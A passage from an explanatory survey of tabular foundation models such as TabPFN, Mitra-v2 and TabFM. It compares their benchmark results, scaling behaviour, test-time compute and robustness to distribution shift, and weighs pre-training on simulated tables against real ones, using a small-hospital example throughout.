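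Extra computation also improves TabFM without changing its weights. Kong and colleagues report that the basic version scores an Elo of 1,769 on classification tables. TabFM+ reaches 1,838 by combining predictions from 32 altered views of each table. TabFM-Auto reaches 1,941 using Google's language model Gemini, which writes code to create new columns for each table. Gemini learned from real text, so this last score does not reflect pre-training on simulated data alone.

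Prior Labs likewise sells a "Thinking" version of TabPFN that spends more computation on each table. In May 2026 it was more than 200 points ahead of every method outside the TabPFN family. The company says this version uses no real data or language models, but it keeps the method secret, so outsiders cannot tell where the gain comes from.

### Conflicting results on TALENT

TALENT, with its 300 tables, is larger than TabArena. It divides each table once, into 64% training rows, 16% validation rows for choosing settings and 20% test rows. Methods run with their default settings, which makes it an easier test against trees than TabArena. Two reports from September 2026 disagree about how Mitra-v2 and TabPFN-3 compare on it:

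| | Amazon's test | LimiX team's test |
|---|---|---|
| Tables used | 274 | 288 |
| Mitra-v2, Elo | 1,480 | 1,269 |
| TabPFN-3, Elo | 1,415 | 1,364 |
| Mitra-v2's lead on classification | +40 | −67 |
| Mitra-v2's lead on numerical answers | +104 | −155 |

Amazon's classification figure covers tables with at most ten categories, as the LimiX team's does.

The choice of tables does not explain the conflict. Amazon left out the 26 tables used to develop rival networks, while the LimiX team left out 12 with more than ten categories, a kind on which Mitra-v2 does especially well. But Mitra-v2 also leads in Amazon's test on tables with at most ten categories, and its lead over TabPFN-3 grows to 119 points when Amazon includes all 300 tables and lets networks use the validation rows as examples.

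More likely, the two teams ran Mitra-v2 differently. Amazon used its full procedure of fine-tuning and averaging eight copies. The LimiX team says it followed the preprocessing and inference steps in Mitra-v2's public code, without tuning, but does not say whether those steps included fine-tuning. Such choices can greatly affect results. In Amazon's own experiments on TabArena, letting Mitra-v2 use 32,768 rows instead of 8,192 added 88 Elo points on tables with numerical answers, which is also where the two TALENT tests disagree most.

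For TabArena, the LimiX team used published results instead of running Mitra-v2 itself, and in its report Mitra-v2 is 137 points ahead of TabPFN-3. TabPFN-3 leads only on benchmarks where the team ran Mitra-v2. This suggests a difference in set-up, although only a third party running both versions could settle it.

Both tests clearly show the pre-trained networks ahead of trees with default settings, though the ranking among the networks is uncertain. In Amazon's test, every current tabular foundation model is more than 225 points above the best method fitted from scratch. In the LimiX team's test, even Mitra-v2 is 175 points above CatBoost.

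### From 1,000 rows to a million

Müller and colleagues predicted in 2025 that the range of tasks on which PFNs excel would widen. The table sizes for which Prior Labs reports leading results have grown quickly:

| Version | Released | Most rows | Weights (classification) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2022 | 1,000 | 26 million |
| Version 2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 7 million |
| Version 2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 11 million |
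| Version 3 | May 2026 | 1 million | 53 million |
| Version 3.5 | September 2026 | 1 million | 220 million |

*TabPFN-2.5* (2025), the original report on version 2.5, describes a network built for up to 50,000 rows, and Prior Labs warns in the model card that it had not tested the network on more. Later reports raise the figure to a generous 100,000, the size of the largest tables in TabArena. Version 3 reached a million rows only for tables with up to 200 columns, whereas version 3.5 accepts up to 6,000 columns.

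Changes in network design account for much of this growth. Versions 2 to 2.6 kept a separate representation for each cell or small group of cells, so the computation needed to compare rows grew with the number of columns times the square of the number of rows. Version 3 first compresses each row into a single list of numbers, an idea from TabICL, so the computation needed to compare rows no longer depends on the number of columns. It also processes rows in batches to save memory. With other efficiency improvements, these changes let one data-centre processor handle a million rows.

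Large tables can also reduce accuracy, because attention averages over all visible rows and thousands of irrelevant rows can outweigh the few that matter. Qu and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which one training row held the answer and up to 15,000 others were distractions. An ordinary version of their network failed at the largest size, while a version that sharpened its attention as the table grew answered every test case correctly. Both had trained for the same number of steps on tables of 1,024 rows, so the improvement came from the design. TabPFN-3 uses the same technique.

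Such progress does not always require more compute. TabICLv2 performs better than the original TabICL and can process a million rows, although Qu and colleagues estimate that it took less compute to pre-train. Prior Labs used larger networks and long training runs, but it changed the design and the generator at the same time, so its reports do not show how much compute contributed.

The range has therefore widened as Müller and colleagues predicted, but not clearly for the reason they gave. They argued that scarce data would make simulated pre-training more valuable, and a table with a million rows is not scarce data. Its inclusion shows that engineers have removed a limit of the early PFNs, which Müller and colleagues also expected. It does not show that the growing gap between compute and data has made these networks more useful.

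### Results by number of rows

The published results do not clearly bear out the prediction that simulated pre-training helps most on small tables:

| Training rows | Result |
|---|---|
| 16 | TabICLv2 beats older methods with default settings and two large language models |
| Under 10,000 (28 TabArena tables) | Mitra-v2 has an average rank of 6.8 |
| 10,000 or more (10 TabArena tables) | Mitra-v2 has an average rank of 5.3 |
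| 10,000 to 100,000 (15 TabArena tables) | TabPFN-3 leads every other single model by 100 Elo |
| 100,000 to 1 million (13 tables chosen by Prior Labs) | TabPFN-3 beats trees tuned for eight hours |
| Over 100,000 (BeyondArena) | Tuned neural networks beat TabPFN-3.5 |

In the 16-row test, only a TabPFN version further trained on real tables did better than TabICLv2. On TabArena, by contrast, Mitra-v2 ranks slightly better on larger tables. The Thinking version of TabPFN-3 is also more dominant on larger tables, with a win rate against tuned trees of at least 93% on all tables and at least 98% on those with 10,000 rows or more.

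These figures do not show that pre-training helps more on large tables, because ranks and win rates also depend on chance. If the hospital holds back a third of its 200 records, it tests each method on only 67 patients. With so few patients, chance often decides which method wins, which pulls the win rate towards 50% even if one method is much better. On a table with 50,000 rows, a method that is only slightly better can win almost every time. A fair test would compare how large each method's errors are as the same table grows.

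The advantage may disappear above 100,000 rows. BeyondArena, a 2026 benchmark, has tables from tiny to a million rows, many of them harder than TabArena's. According to the TabPFN-3.5 report, BeyondArena found that tuned conventional methods beat the best tabular foundation models on tables with many rows. Hutter, one of the benchmark's creators, had no commercial reason to favour that result. TabPFN-3.5 has since narrowed the gap and comes first in every group of tables below 100,000 rows, but tuned neural networks remain ahead on larger ones. Prior Labs' claim to lead up to a million rows therefore holds for its own selection of tables, but not for this broader one.

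### How many records pre-training is worth

The most direct estimate still comes from Hollmann and colleagues, who found that TabPFN needed half as many rows as untuned CatBoost. If that held for our hospital, pre-training would help as much as data from another 200 patients.

Learning curves, which show how error falls as rows are added, allow a rough check. Tao and colleagues took the six largest classification tables in TabArena and gave Mitra-v2 between 512 and 32,768 training rows as context for its predictions. Its error fell by 28% on average over these six doublings, or about 5% per doubling, with a faster decline of about 7% per doubling up to 8,192 rows. TabFM's error is roughly 11% lower than tuned CatBoost's. At these rates, a reduction of that size takes one and a half to two doublings, or about three to four times as many rows.

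This figure is probably too high for a small table. The networks in the experiment had already been fine-tuned on up to 8,192 rows, which makes the rows they used afterwards look less valuable. Error also usually falls faster when there are few rows, so fewer extra rows would bring the same improvement. The value of extra rows varies widely between tasks. Error fell by 66% on a table about airline passengers' satisfaction, but by only 3% on one about food delivery times.

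Prior Labs has published curves that compare TabPFN-3 directly with trees. TabPFN-3 stays ahead throughout, but the curves start at 100,000 rows. A hospital would find it far more useful to see curves from 50 to 2,000 rows that include tuned trees and show errors instead of ranks.

### Tests in medicine and finance

Benchmarks average over many kinds of table, while a hospital cares about one. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost on eight medical tables. On four of them, both methods score at least 0.979 out of 1, which leaves little to compare. The other four are more informative:

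| Medical table | TabPFN-3 | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.842 ± 0.028 | 0.828 ± 0.022 |
| Heart disease | 0.901 ± 0.029 | 0.885 ± 0.041 |
| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.792 ± 0.010 | 0.819 ± 0.005 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 0.759 ± 0.005 | 0.792 ± 0.002 |

The standard public tables for diabetes and heart disease contain fewer than 1,000 patients, whereas the MIMIC and eICU databases contain tens of thousands of intensive-care stays or more. TabPFN-3 is ahead on the diabetes and heart disease tables, but by less than the reported uncertainty. It is behind on the intensive-care tables by much more than the uncertainty. This is the pattern one would expect if its advantage shrinks with more data, but the tables also differ in other ways, so the number of patients may not be the cause.

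For a hospital with 200 records, this suggests trying both TabPFN-3 and a tree-based method without expecting a clear winner, since a difference of 0.015 would be impossible to detect with so few patients.

In a more favourable test from finance, Huang found that TabFM forecast earnings changes more accurately than several tree-based methods and a fine-tuned language model. It ran faster than the language model but slower than some of the tree-based methods. Huang cautions that this was a single task and that no type of model is likely to be best for every task.

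### When new cases differ from the old ones

TabArena draws its training and test rows from the same population, but a hospital may use its records to predict outcomes for patients from a different area or a later year. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine networks under this kind of change, called distribution shift. They used three real tables and measured AUC on new rows from both the original population and a different one.

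| Task | Training rows | What changes in the new population |
|---|---|---|
| Will a borrower repay a home equity loan? | 2,220 | Share of borrowers who repay |
| Does a child have high levels of lead in the blood? | 11,807 | Household poverty |
| Will a person vote? | 37,548 | Region of the United States |

The July 2026 study reports AUC losses of 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the network and the task. The losses were largest for the blood tests and smallest for voting. Networks that did better on the original population generally did better on the new one. Two of the nine networks, TabFM and LimiX, needed too much computation to produce results for the voting table.

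Loza and colleagues did not test tree-based methods, so their study cannot show whether pre-trained networks cope with change better or worse than these alternatives. They also conclude that pre-training on real tables does not make networks more robust, but their results provide little evidence on this question because their "real" group includes TabFM and TabPFN-3, which learned entirely from simulated tables.

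BeyondArena includes conventional methods. Some of its tests require predictions about a group missing from the training rows, such as a new hospital, and others require predictions about a later period. Tuned neural networks fitted from scratch did best on both kinds of test. Table size may be part of the reason, because many of the tables used to test predictions about a later period are also large. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional methods.

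Before training version 3.5, Prior Labs changed its generator to produce more realistic tables in which the hidden answers belong to a different group from the visible ones. This may have helped on real tables of that kind, but the company also enlarged the network and changed how it represents each cell. For some of the grouped tables, Prior Labs also told its networks which group each row belonged to, a slight departure from the usual BeyondArena procedure. A hospital that wants to use records from one site for patients at another should therefore first test the network on patients from the second site.

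## How much more computing power improves the results

The forecast by Müller and colleagues depends on its fourth step, which says that more compute spent on simulated pre-training improves the predictions. Researchers usually describe such improvements with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs:

L(C) = A C^(−α) + L₀

C is the training compute and L is the error. L₀ is the loss floor, the error that remains however much compute goes into training. The rest of the error, A C^(−α), is the reducible part. A sets its size, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

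Suppose, for example, that a network has an error of 0.40, made up of a floor of 0.30 and a reducible part of 0.10, and that α is 0.2. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.2), or about 0.63.

| Compute | Error | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | |
| 10 | 0.363 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 0.340 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.325 | 0.015 |

Each tenfold increase in compute requires ten times as much as the one before and improves the results less. Halving the reducible part takes 32 times the compute. A better generator can help far more by lowering the floor. Once this network's compute has increased a hundredfold, lowering the floor by 0.03 would help as much as a further thousandfold increase in compute.

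For our hospital, the error floor comes mainly from having only 200 records and from a generator that doesn't match its patients perfectly. Training longer on the same kind of tables fixes neither problem.

### Six thousand small networks

Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, tested whether the formula holds for networks trained on simulated tables. Two of the seven authors, including Hutter, list Prior Labs as an affiliation. The team did 6,075 training runs with a simplified TabPFN version 2 design and the original TabICL generator. The networks had 1,826 to 553,482 weights. The runs differed in eight settings, such as the number of layers, the learning rate and the largest table the generator could produce.

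For each compute budget, the researchers took the best result that any run had reached within that budget. They fitted the formula to the results up to 10¹⁶ operations and extended it to 10¹⁷. To check the extended formula, they trained 45 more networks with about 10¹⁷ operations each and tested them on new simulated tables and 21 real tables from TabArena.

| Measure | Formula at 10¹⁷ operations | Best result at 10¹⁷ operations |
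|---|---|---|
| Loss on simulated tables | 0.769 | 0.770 |
| Loss on real tables | 0.289 | 0.309 |
| AUC on real tables | 0.873 | 0.877 |

All three measures kept improving with compute, which supports the fourth step. The formula's predictions were almost exact on simulated tables. On real tables, the loss was 7% higher than predicted, while AUC was slightly better than predicted. AUC depends only on how a network ranks the patients, whereas the loss also depends on the probabilities it gives them. The formula is therefore less reliable for a hospital that needs the probabilities.

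Hog and colleagues tabulate the errors of these fits but not their exponents or floors. The results were still improving at the largest budget, so any floor for real tables would be an extrapolation.

The study's computing budgets were also tiny compared with those of current networks. The largest network in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* took about 10²² operations to train, assuming its processors ran at a third of their top speed. That is roughly 100,000 times the largest budget in this study. The check at 10¹⁷ operations goes only tenfold beyond the fitted range, and reaching current networks would take five more tenfold increases.

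### What to spend the compute on

A developer with ten times the compute can train a larger network, train on more simulated tables, or do both. Hog and colleagues found that the best split put more of the extra compute into network size when they tested networks on simulated tables, and more into training data when they tested on real tables.

A likely reason is that the simulated test tables came from the same generator as the training tables. A larger network can match that generator's prior more closely, which helps fully on simulated tables but only partly on real ones. The simulated test tables were also unusually wide. Half of the score came from tables with 50 to 150 columns, although no training table in the 6,075 runs had more than 16. Hog and colleagues recommend measuring performance on both kinds of test and choosing a split between the two that the results favor.

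The size of the simulated tables matters too. Hog and colleagues compared runs limited to tables of at most 100 rows and 4 columns with runs that allowed up to 400 rows and 16 columns. Neither limit was best at every amount of compute, and the best runs used tables with more rows and more columns as compute grew.

A table at the upper limit has 16 times as many cells as one at the lower limit, so a network can train on far fewer of them with a small computing budget. With the larger tables, AUC on real data stayed flat at first as computing power increased, then rose sharply, then slowly. With small tables, a network trains on many examples but never learns to handle the larger tables it is given later.

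Developers of full-scale networks handle this by moving from small tables to large ones during training. Kumo Tabular begins with tables of 1,024 rows and ends with tables of up to 60,000. The first stage takes over 90% of the training steps but at most 62% of the processor time. Kong and colleagues double the number of rows three times while training TabFM, from 2,048 to 16,384, and halve the number of tables per step each time to keep the amount of computation constant. *TabDPT-Turbo* (2026), whose predecessor learned from real tables, compares two identical networks and reports that the one trained with up to 16,384 rows consistently outperformed the one limited to 1,024.

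Useful simulated tables therefore take more computing power to produce as networks improve. The results don't show what happens when a developer runs an unchanged generator for longer.

### Why a few test tables are not enough

When researchers try thousands of settings and keep the one that scores best, its score is partly due to luck. Suppose 100 networks are equally good overall, but each one's AUC on any single table is typically 0.01 above or below its average. The network that scores best on one table will seem about 0.025 better than it is, while the network with the best average across 20 tables will seem only about 0.006 better.

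Hog and colleagues measured this effect by choosing the best settings on some of their real tables and testing them on another. The chosen settings did worse on the new table than on those used to choose them. For the loss, eight tables were enough to make this gap smaller than the formula's fitting error, but AUC required 20, the most they could test. A scaling law can fit its data closely and still overestimate performance on a new table, including a hospital's.

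### Larger networks at full scale

*LimiX-2* trained six versions of its network, from 12.5 million to 406 million weights, with the same generator and training method. Its results include those on BCCO, the team's own collection of 156 tables, many with missing values.

| Benchmark | Elo at 12.5 million weights | Elo at 406 million weights | Fitted gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabArena | 1,823 | 2,069 | 46 |
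| TALENT, classification | 1,345 | 1,480 | 26 |
| TALENT, numerical answers | 1,546 | 1,663 | 19 |
| BCCO, classification | 1,239 | 1,329 | 17 |
| BCCO, numerical answers | 1,736 | 1,924 | 35 |

A gain of 46 points means the larger network should win about 57% of tests against one half its size. The team found no clear sign that the gains were leveling off. Extending their fitted formula to 2 billion weights gives a predicted TabArena rating of about 2,150.

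However, a loss floor would not show up in Elo. If three successive networks have errors of 0.310, 0.305 and 0.3025 on every table, each beats the one before it every time, even though the second improvement is half as large as the first. Elo can therefore rise in a straight line while the error levels off.

To estimate how much a doubling would help our hospital, we have to convert Elo into error. TabFM's lead of 379 points over tuned CatBoost corresponded to about 11% less error, and Mitra-v2's lead of 128 points over TabPFN-3 to about 2% less. At those rates, the 46 points from one doubling would reduce the error by about 1% and raise an AUC of 0.800 to about 0.802. If compute grows 98-fold in five years and all of it goes into larger networks, their size can double six or seven times, which would raise the hospital's AUC to 0.81 or 0.82. That gain would be worthwhile, but the estimate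 assumes that the trend continues to networks with tens of billions of weights.

The three Kumo Tabular networks come closer to a test of compute itself, because the larger ones also trained on more tables:

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 27 million | 61 million | 214 million |
| Simulated tables | 39 million | 71 million | 138 million |
| H100 hours | 800 | 3,600 | 11,600 |
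| Forecasts averaged for each prediction | 8 | 8 | 16 |

In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, larger networks were consistently more accurate, but some of the large network's advantage may come from averaging twice as many forecasts. The medium and large networks also have more layers than the small one.

Larger networks need enough training before they outperform smaller ones. In *TabDPT-Turbo*, the full network overtook a version with half as many layers only after about 500 epochs, or rounds of training. A developer who could not train that long would have got better results from the smaller network. Kaushal, Yasafova and Rish study this trade-off between size and training time in *MegaTabICL* (2026). Hog and colleagues, who cite that paper, think earlier scaling studies did not sufficiently check their formulas beyond the range used to fit them.

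### Small networks that match large ones

Mitra-v2 is the main evidence that better results don't require larger networks. It has about 76 million weights and matches TabFM on TabArena. Tao and colleagues attribute its performance to a more varied generator, a wider range of table sizes and better optimisation. They kept the first Mitra's 12 layers because the gains from adding layers had begun to level off at that depth.

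Mitra-v2 is a much smaller network than TabFM, although it uses far more computation on each new table. Tao and colleagues report that TabFM has 1.6 billion weights, which would make Mitra-v2 about 5% as large. Kong and colleagues, who built TabFM, list 408.7 million for their "400M checkpoint", which would make Mitra-v2 about 19% as large. Google probably produced two versions of different widths, with Tao and colleagues citing the larger one. Nearly all of the 408.7 million weights are in a 24-layer section with a width of 1,024, and doubling that width would quadruple the section's weights from 403 million to 1.61 billion.

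Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *LimiX-2M*. Their network has 2 million weights but outperforms TabPFN version 2 (7 million) and the original TabICL (27 million) on most benchmarks. Some of the authors work for Stable AI, which develops LimiX.

Wang and colleagues first showed that TabPFN version 2 leaves much of its capacity unused. Each layer represents a table cell as a list of 192 numbers. When they compressed these lists to vary in only 50 independent directions, the average AUC fell only from 0.918 to 0.914. This is because TabPFN version 2 multiplies each input number, such as a patient's age, by a fixed list of weights, so all the numbers in the resulting list change together.

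LimiX-2M instead compares the age with a set of reference values and produces a number for each, which is higher the closer the age is to that value. The first layer can then easily represent a sudden change in risk at 65. The network also compares patients within each column before it combines the columns. These changes improved accuracy and reduced the computation needed for training.

### Compute and ideas since 2022

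Comparing successive networks gives a rough idea of how much of the progress came from size. The table uses TabArena ratings from *LimiX-2* and, for TabPFN, from *TabPFN-3.5*.

| Change | Weights | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest LimiX-2 to largest | 12.5 to 406 million | 246 |
| Original LimiX to smallest LimiX-2 | 16 to 12.5 million | about 480 |
| TabICL to TabICLv2, classification | 27 to 28 million | 163 |
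| TabPFN-3 to TabPFN-3.5-Fast | 53 to 84 million | about 150 |
| Mitra to Mitra-v2, classification | 76 to 76 million | 402 |

Only the first row isolates the effect of size. In the other rows, size changed little or fell, so most of the gain must come from better generators, network designs and training methods, or from longer training. For instance, at LimiX-2's rate of 46 points per doubling, size would explain only about 30 of the 150 points TabPFN-3.5-Fast gained.

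The gains of LimiX and Mitra need to be interpreted with some caution. The smallest LimiX-2 and the original LimiX were rated in slightly different comparisons. The first Mitra could not run on 32% of the classification tables, so TabArena substituted other scores for those tables. Mitra's 402-point gain therefore partly reflects the wider range of tables that Mitra-v2 can handle.

Mitra-v2 probably also used more training compute than the first Mitra, although it has the same number of weights. It trained on fewer tables, 28.7 million instead of 45 million, but its largest tables had 31 times as many cells. Amazon trained it on 32 H200 processors and the first Mitra on eight older A100s. Tao and colleagues are right that its accuracy does not come from a larger network, but the extra compute may still have contributed.

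TabICLv2 is the clearest evidence that better ideas can improve results without more compute, because Qu and colleagues estimate that it took less compute to pre-train than the original TabICL. They attribute its gains to the synthetic data generator, the network design and Muon, a newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting the network's weights to reduce its errors). Mitra-v2 and Kumo Tabular also use Muon. If scores rose with network size at the rate they did for LimiX-2, a network would have to be about 12 times as large to gain 163 points through size alone.

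Good ideas also spread quickly. TabFM encodes each number as a set of sine and cosine waves, which helps a network distinguish similar values, and both Kumo Tabular and TabPFN-3.5 have adopted the method. A university laboratory with a fixed budget can use such a method too, though it can't match 11,600 hours of computing on H100s.

Compute has also grown. Training TabPFN version 2 took 2,700 hours on consumer graphics cards. If one H100 does the work of ten such cards, the largest Kumo Tabular network used about 43 times as much compute, less than two years after TabPFN version 2 was released. Compute could grow this fast because the early networks needed so little of it, and this growth cannot continue for long on existing budgets.

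The two causes are hard to separate because ideas often make extra compute usable. After longer runs and larger networks became unstable, NVIDIA's researchers changed how their network scales attention. A less precise number format in the first stage of training their regression networks made one internal setting grow to about 30 times its usual value and worsened the predictions. Prior Labs says that a more varied generator let it extend TabPFN-3's training to more than 8 trillion tokens, with the model still learning from the new tables.

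A cleaner test would be to train the 2022 design with today's compute and today's design with 2022 compute. Without that test, the comparisons above suggest that ideas have contributed more than size but don't give a reliable percentage. This weakens the fifth step of the argument, since Müller and colleagues expect these networks to spread because compute grows. If most gains depend on new ideas, progress could slow while compute keeps growing, or continue after compute stops growing.

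### Compute spent on each new table

Compute can also improve a forecast after pre-training, most simply by averaging several forecasts. Kumo Tabular, for example, processes the same table 8 or 16 times with the columns in different orders, the numbers on different scales and the categories relabelled. An exact Bayesian forecast would not depend on the order of the columns, so differences between these forecasts are errors that averaging can reduce.

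If the errors that differ between forecasts are independent, the average squared error of K forecasts is

b + v/K

where v comes from the errors that differ and b from those that all the forecasts share. Averaging eight forecasts removes seven eighths of v, and increasing the number to 32 removes only another 9%. The shared error b, which includes the effect of any pattern missing from the generator, acts as a floor, just as L₀ does in pre-training.

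Besides combining forecasts, TabFM+ adds new columns calculated from the existing ones and adjusts the final probabilities. In the *LimiX-2* comparison, it scores 44 points higher than TabFM on TabArena, about as much as LimiX-2 gains from doubling in size. Kong and colleagues report a gain of 134 points on tables with numerical answers.

TabPFN-3's Thinking mode helps most on big tables. Prior Labs reports that it leads the four-hour version of AutoGluon 1.5 by 220 points on the 15 TabArena tables with at least 10,000 rows. On all 51 tables, it leads by just over 100 points and takes less than a tenth of AutoGluon's time. The newer version in *TabPFN-3.5* is up to 12 times faster, but on BeyondArena it adds only 20 points to the ordinary network, enough to win about 53% of tests. It is unclear whether the gain is smaller because the ordinary network has improved or because BeyondArena's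 tables are different.

Unlike pre-training, this computation must be repeated for every table, and some methods need much more of it than others. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* reports that its largest network ranks above LimiX-2 on TabArena and predicts 36 times faster. Even the slower methods are practical for a hospital with 200 records.

The greater danger for such a hospital is that a program will choose changes that don't really improve the forecasts. TabFM-Auto repeatedly writes new columns and keeps those that improve its forecasts on withheld training rows. With 200 patients, some columns will seem to help by chance, just as the best of many networks looks better than it is on a few test tables. Averaging forecasts avoids this problem because it does not use the patients' outcomes to choose between alternatives. If the hospital does let a program choose, it should check the result on patients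 whose data it withheld from the program.

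## Pre-training on simulated data compared with real data

Most of the leading networks on TabArena were trained only on simulated tables, but this doesn't show that they would have done worse if trained on real ones. A direct test trains similar networks on simulated data, real data or both, and compares them on real tasks that were not used in training. Researchers have run such tests on single tables and on linked databases. For time series, the main evidence comes from finished models that differ in more than their training data.

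### Single tables

Türkmen and colleagues found that a small network learned more from the best generators' data than from real tables. But developers can also use both synthetic and real data.

Because real tables are scarce, developers turn each one into many tasks. TabDPT, a network trained on real tables, learns to predict each column of a table from the others, so a table with ten columns provides ten tasks. Leaving out some of the columns it predicts from provides more. Even so, Grabocka (2026), in *FTFM*, counts only 123 tables in TabDPT's collection, while TabPFN version 2 learned from about 130 million simulated ones.

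Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Real-TabPFN*, combined the two approaches. Three of the six authors also wrote the position paper that argues for simulation. They took the finished TabPFN version 2 and continued its training on 71 tables from OpenML and Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Each of the 20,000 training steps used one table with up to 20,000 rows, so the network returned to each table about 280 times. A network could easily memorise 71 tables this way and forget what it had learned from the simulations. To prevent this, the researchers changed the weights very slowly and added a penalty to the loss:

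penalty = (λ/2) × ‖w − w₀‖²

The penalty grows as the current weights w move away from their original values w₀, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

The 29 test tables had at most 10,000 rows. To keep them out of training, Garg and colleagues trained only on tables with more than 10,000 rows. They also compared the tables' names, shapes and columns, searched for identical rows, and read the descriptions to find tables drawn from the same original source.

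The extra training raised the mean normalised AUC from 0.954 to 0.976. The best method scores 1, so the average gap to it fell by about half, though the gain in ordinary AUC may be much smaller.

The choice of real tables mattered more than their number. Training on about 97,000 tables from Common Crawl made the network worse, while training on 658 from GitTables improved it, though less than training on the 71 chosen by hand. Garg and colleagues attribute the Common Crawl result mainly to the small size of the tables, which averaged only about 100 rows and seven columns.

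Longer tables may also explain part of the improvement. TabPFN version 2 had trained with about 2,000 rows per table, and the gain from real tables grew when the researchers used more rows. Continuing to train a second network on equally long simulated tables would have separated the effect of length from that of real data, but Garg and colleagues do not report doing this.

Grabocka trained a network called FTFM in three stages, and the results have the same problem:

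| Training tables | Rows per table | GPU hours | Mean error on 38 TabArena tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 1,024 | 1,600 | 0.1692 |
| Half simulated, half real | 256 to 16,384 | 540 | 0.1620 |
| Half simulated, half real | 256 to 32,768 | 288 | 0.1614 |

The error fell by 4% in the stage that introduced real tables, but this stage also introduced much longer tables. Hülskamp and colleagues found that longer simulated tables alone can improve a network, so real tables may account for only part of the 4%.

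Grabocka used TabDPT's collection but removed 15 of its 123 tables because they overlapped with TabArena or BeyondArena. Training on the full collection would have included some of the test data. Researchers therefore need to recheck a collection of real tables whenever a new benchmark appears.

FTFM came first of 29 methods on BeyondArena's classification tables, but only 17th on those that require predictions about a later period. Grabocka explains that its training included no such tasks. Half of the tables used later in training were real, and some may well have covered several years. But the program chose at random which rows to show and which to hide, so the network never had to predict later rows from earlier ones, even in tables that covered several years.

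A network can also rank among the best without training on any real tables. On the 38 TabArena tables, TabFM has a mean error of 0.1607, slightly lower than FTFM's 0.1632, although TabFM is also far larger. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), a report from Neuralk-AI, describes another network trained only on simulated tables, which ranked fourth among 109 TabArena entries in November 2026. The report notes that real tables contain patterns a generator may miss, but relying on them limits the number of different training tables, and they must not overlap with the test tables. Prior Labs also trained TabPFN-3 only on simulated tables, although it had offered a version of TabPFN-2.5 with further training on real ones.

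### Linked databases

Hospitals usually keep their records in several linked tables. One might have a row for each patient, another a row for each visit, and a third a row for each blood test. Each visit's row includes the patient's number, which is called a foreign key. To predict whether a patient will return, a network has to combine information from all these tables.

Because most such databases are private, networks for them have had little to learn from. Kothapalli, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *PLUREL*, report that one earlier network trained on only six. Their own generator, PluRel, creates complete databases in three steps:

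1. It draws a schema, the plan of which tables exist and which refer to which. Each database has 3 to 20 tables, arranged around a central table, in a hierarchy or in clusters.
2. It links the rows. The program divides the rows of two tables into groups and strongly favours links between matching groups. With two equal groups of patients and two of visits, about 99.8% of visits would link to a patient in the matching group.
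3. It fills in the values with a structural causal model for each table. The values in a row can also depend on the rows it links to, so a patient's age can affect what happens at a visit. Tables of events also have trends and cycles over time.

Kothapalli and colleagues trained networks to predict hidden cells in simulated databases, using between 8 and 1,024 databases and between 0.5 billion and 32 billion tokens, counting each cell as one token. They then fitted a scaling law to the loss on new simulated databases, with the number of databases in place of compute. The law, fitted to results for up to 512 databases, predicted the loss at 1,024 reasonably well. This is a modest test, since 1,024 is only double the largest number used in the fit.

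The number of simulated databases and the length of training had to increase together. With 32 databases or fewer, longer training made the network worse on real databases because it overfitted to the simulated ones. With many databases, longer training helped, but the loss on real databases eventually levelled off. Kothapalli and colleagues attribute this plateau to differences between the real and simulated databases.

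They then compared three kinds of pre-training on 18 tasks from six public databases. For pre-training on real data, they trained the network on five of the databases and tested it on the sixth. The table shows AUC for yes-or-no answers. For numerical answers, it shows R², the share of their variation that the forecasts explain.

| Pre-training | Mean AUC, 10 tasks | Mean R², 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
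| Real only | 0.692 | 0.226 |
| Simulated only | 0.685 | 0.152 |
| Simulated, then real | 0.704 | 0.257 |

Simulated data alone did worse than real data alone on 12 of the 18 tasks. Nearly all of the difference came from tasks with numerical answers, where simulated data did worse on seven of eight. On the ten tasks with yes-or-no answers, each did better on five.

On 14 tasks, networks pre-trained on simulated data and then trained on real data did better than networks trained on real data alone. The largest gain in AUC was 7.4 percentage points, to 0.862, for predicting whether users of a question-and-answer site would stay active. The average gain in AUC was only 1.2 points, less than twice its standard error over repeated runs, but the average gain in R² was about five times its standard error. The pre-trained networks also trained for longer in total, which may explain some of their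 advantage.

A network's score after training on simulated data was a poor guide to how well it would perform after further training on real data. Kothapalli and colleagues repeated the comparison with a network trained on half as many simulated databases. This network scored worse than the first before training on real data, but slightly better afterwards.

### When simulated databases beat real ones

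Abolhasani and Ganapathy obtained a different result in *Path to Prior-Data Fitted Relational Models via Learned Latent Multi-table Representations* (October 2026). They trained a network called Griffin, which collects information from linked rows and summarises it as a list of numbers. TabICL then predicts the answer from these summaries and 1,024 examples with known answers. Neither network is trained on the test task.

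The pre-training used two kinds of simulated databases, both made with PluRel's method. One set of 500 had the real schema of an SAP sales database, filled with artificial values. The other 9,143 had both artificial schemas and artificial values. The table shows the mean AUC on two groups of real tasks. The averages for artificial schemas alone are calculated from the published scores for each group of tasks.

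| Griffin's pre-training | First group, 10 tasks | Second group, 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Real databases | 0.634 | 0.622 |
| Artificial schemas only | 0.606 | 0.627 |
| SAP schema, then artificial schemas | 0.646 | 0.652 |
| Real databases, then both simulated stages | 0.672 | 0.655 |
| Real and simulated databases shuffled together | 0.628 | 0.631 |

Pre-training on the two simulated stages together beat pre-training on real databases in both groups, though by only 1.7 standard errors in the first. Adding the same stages after real databases gave the best result in the first group and a tie in the second.

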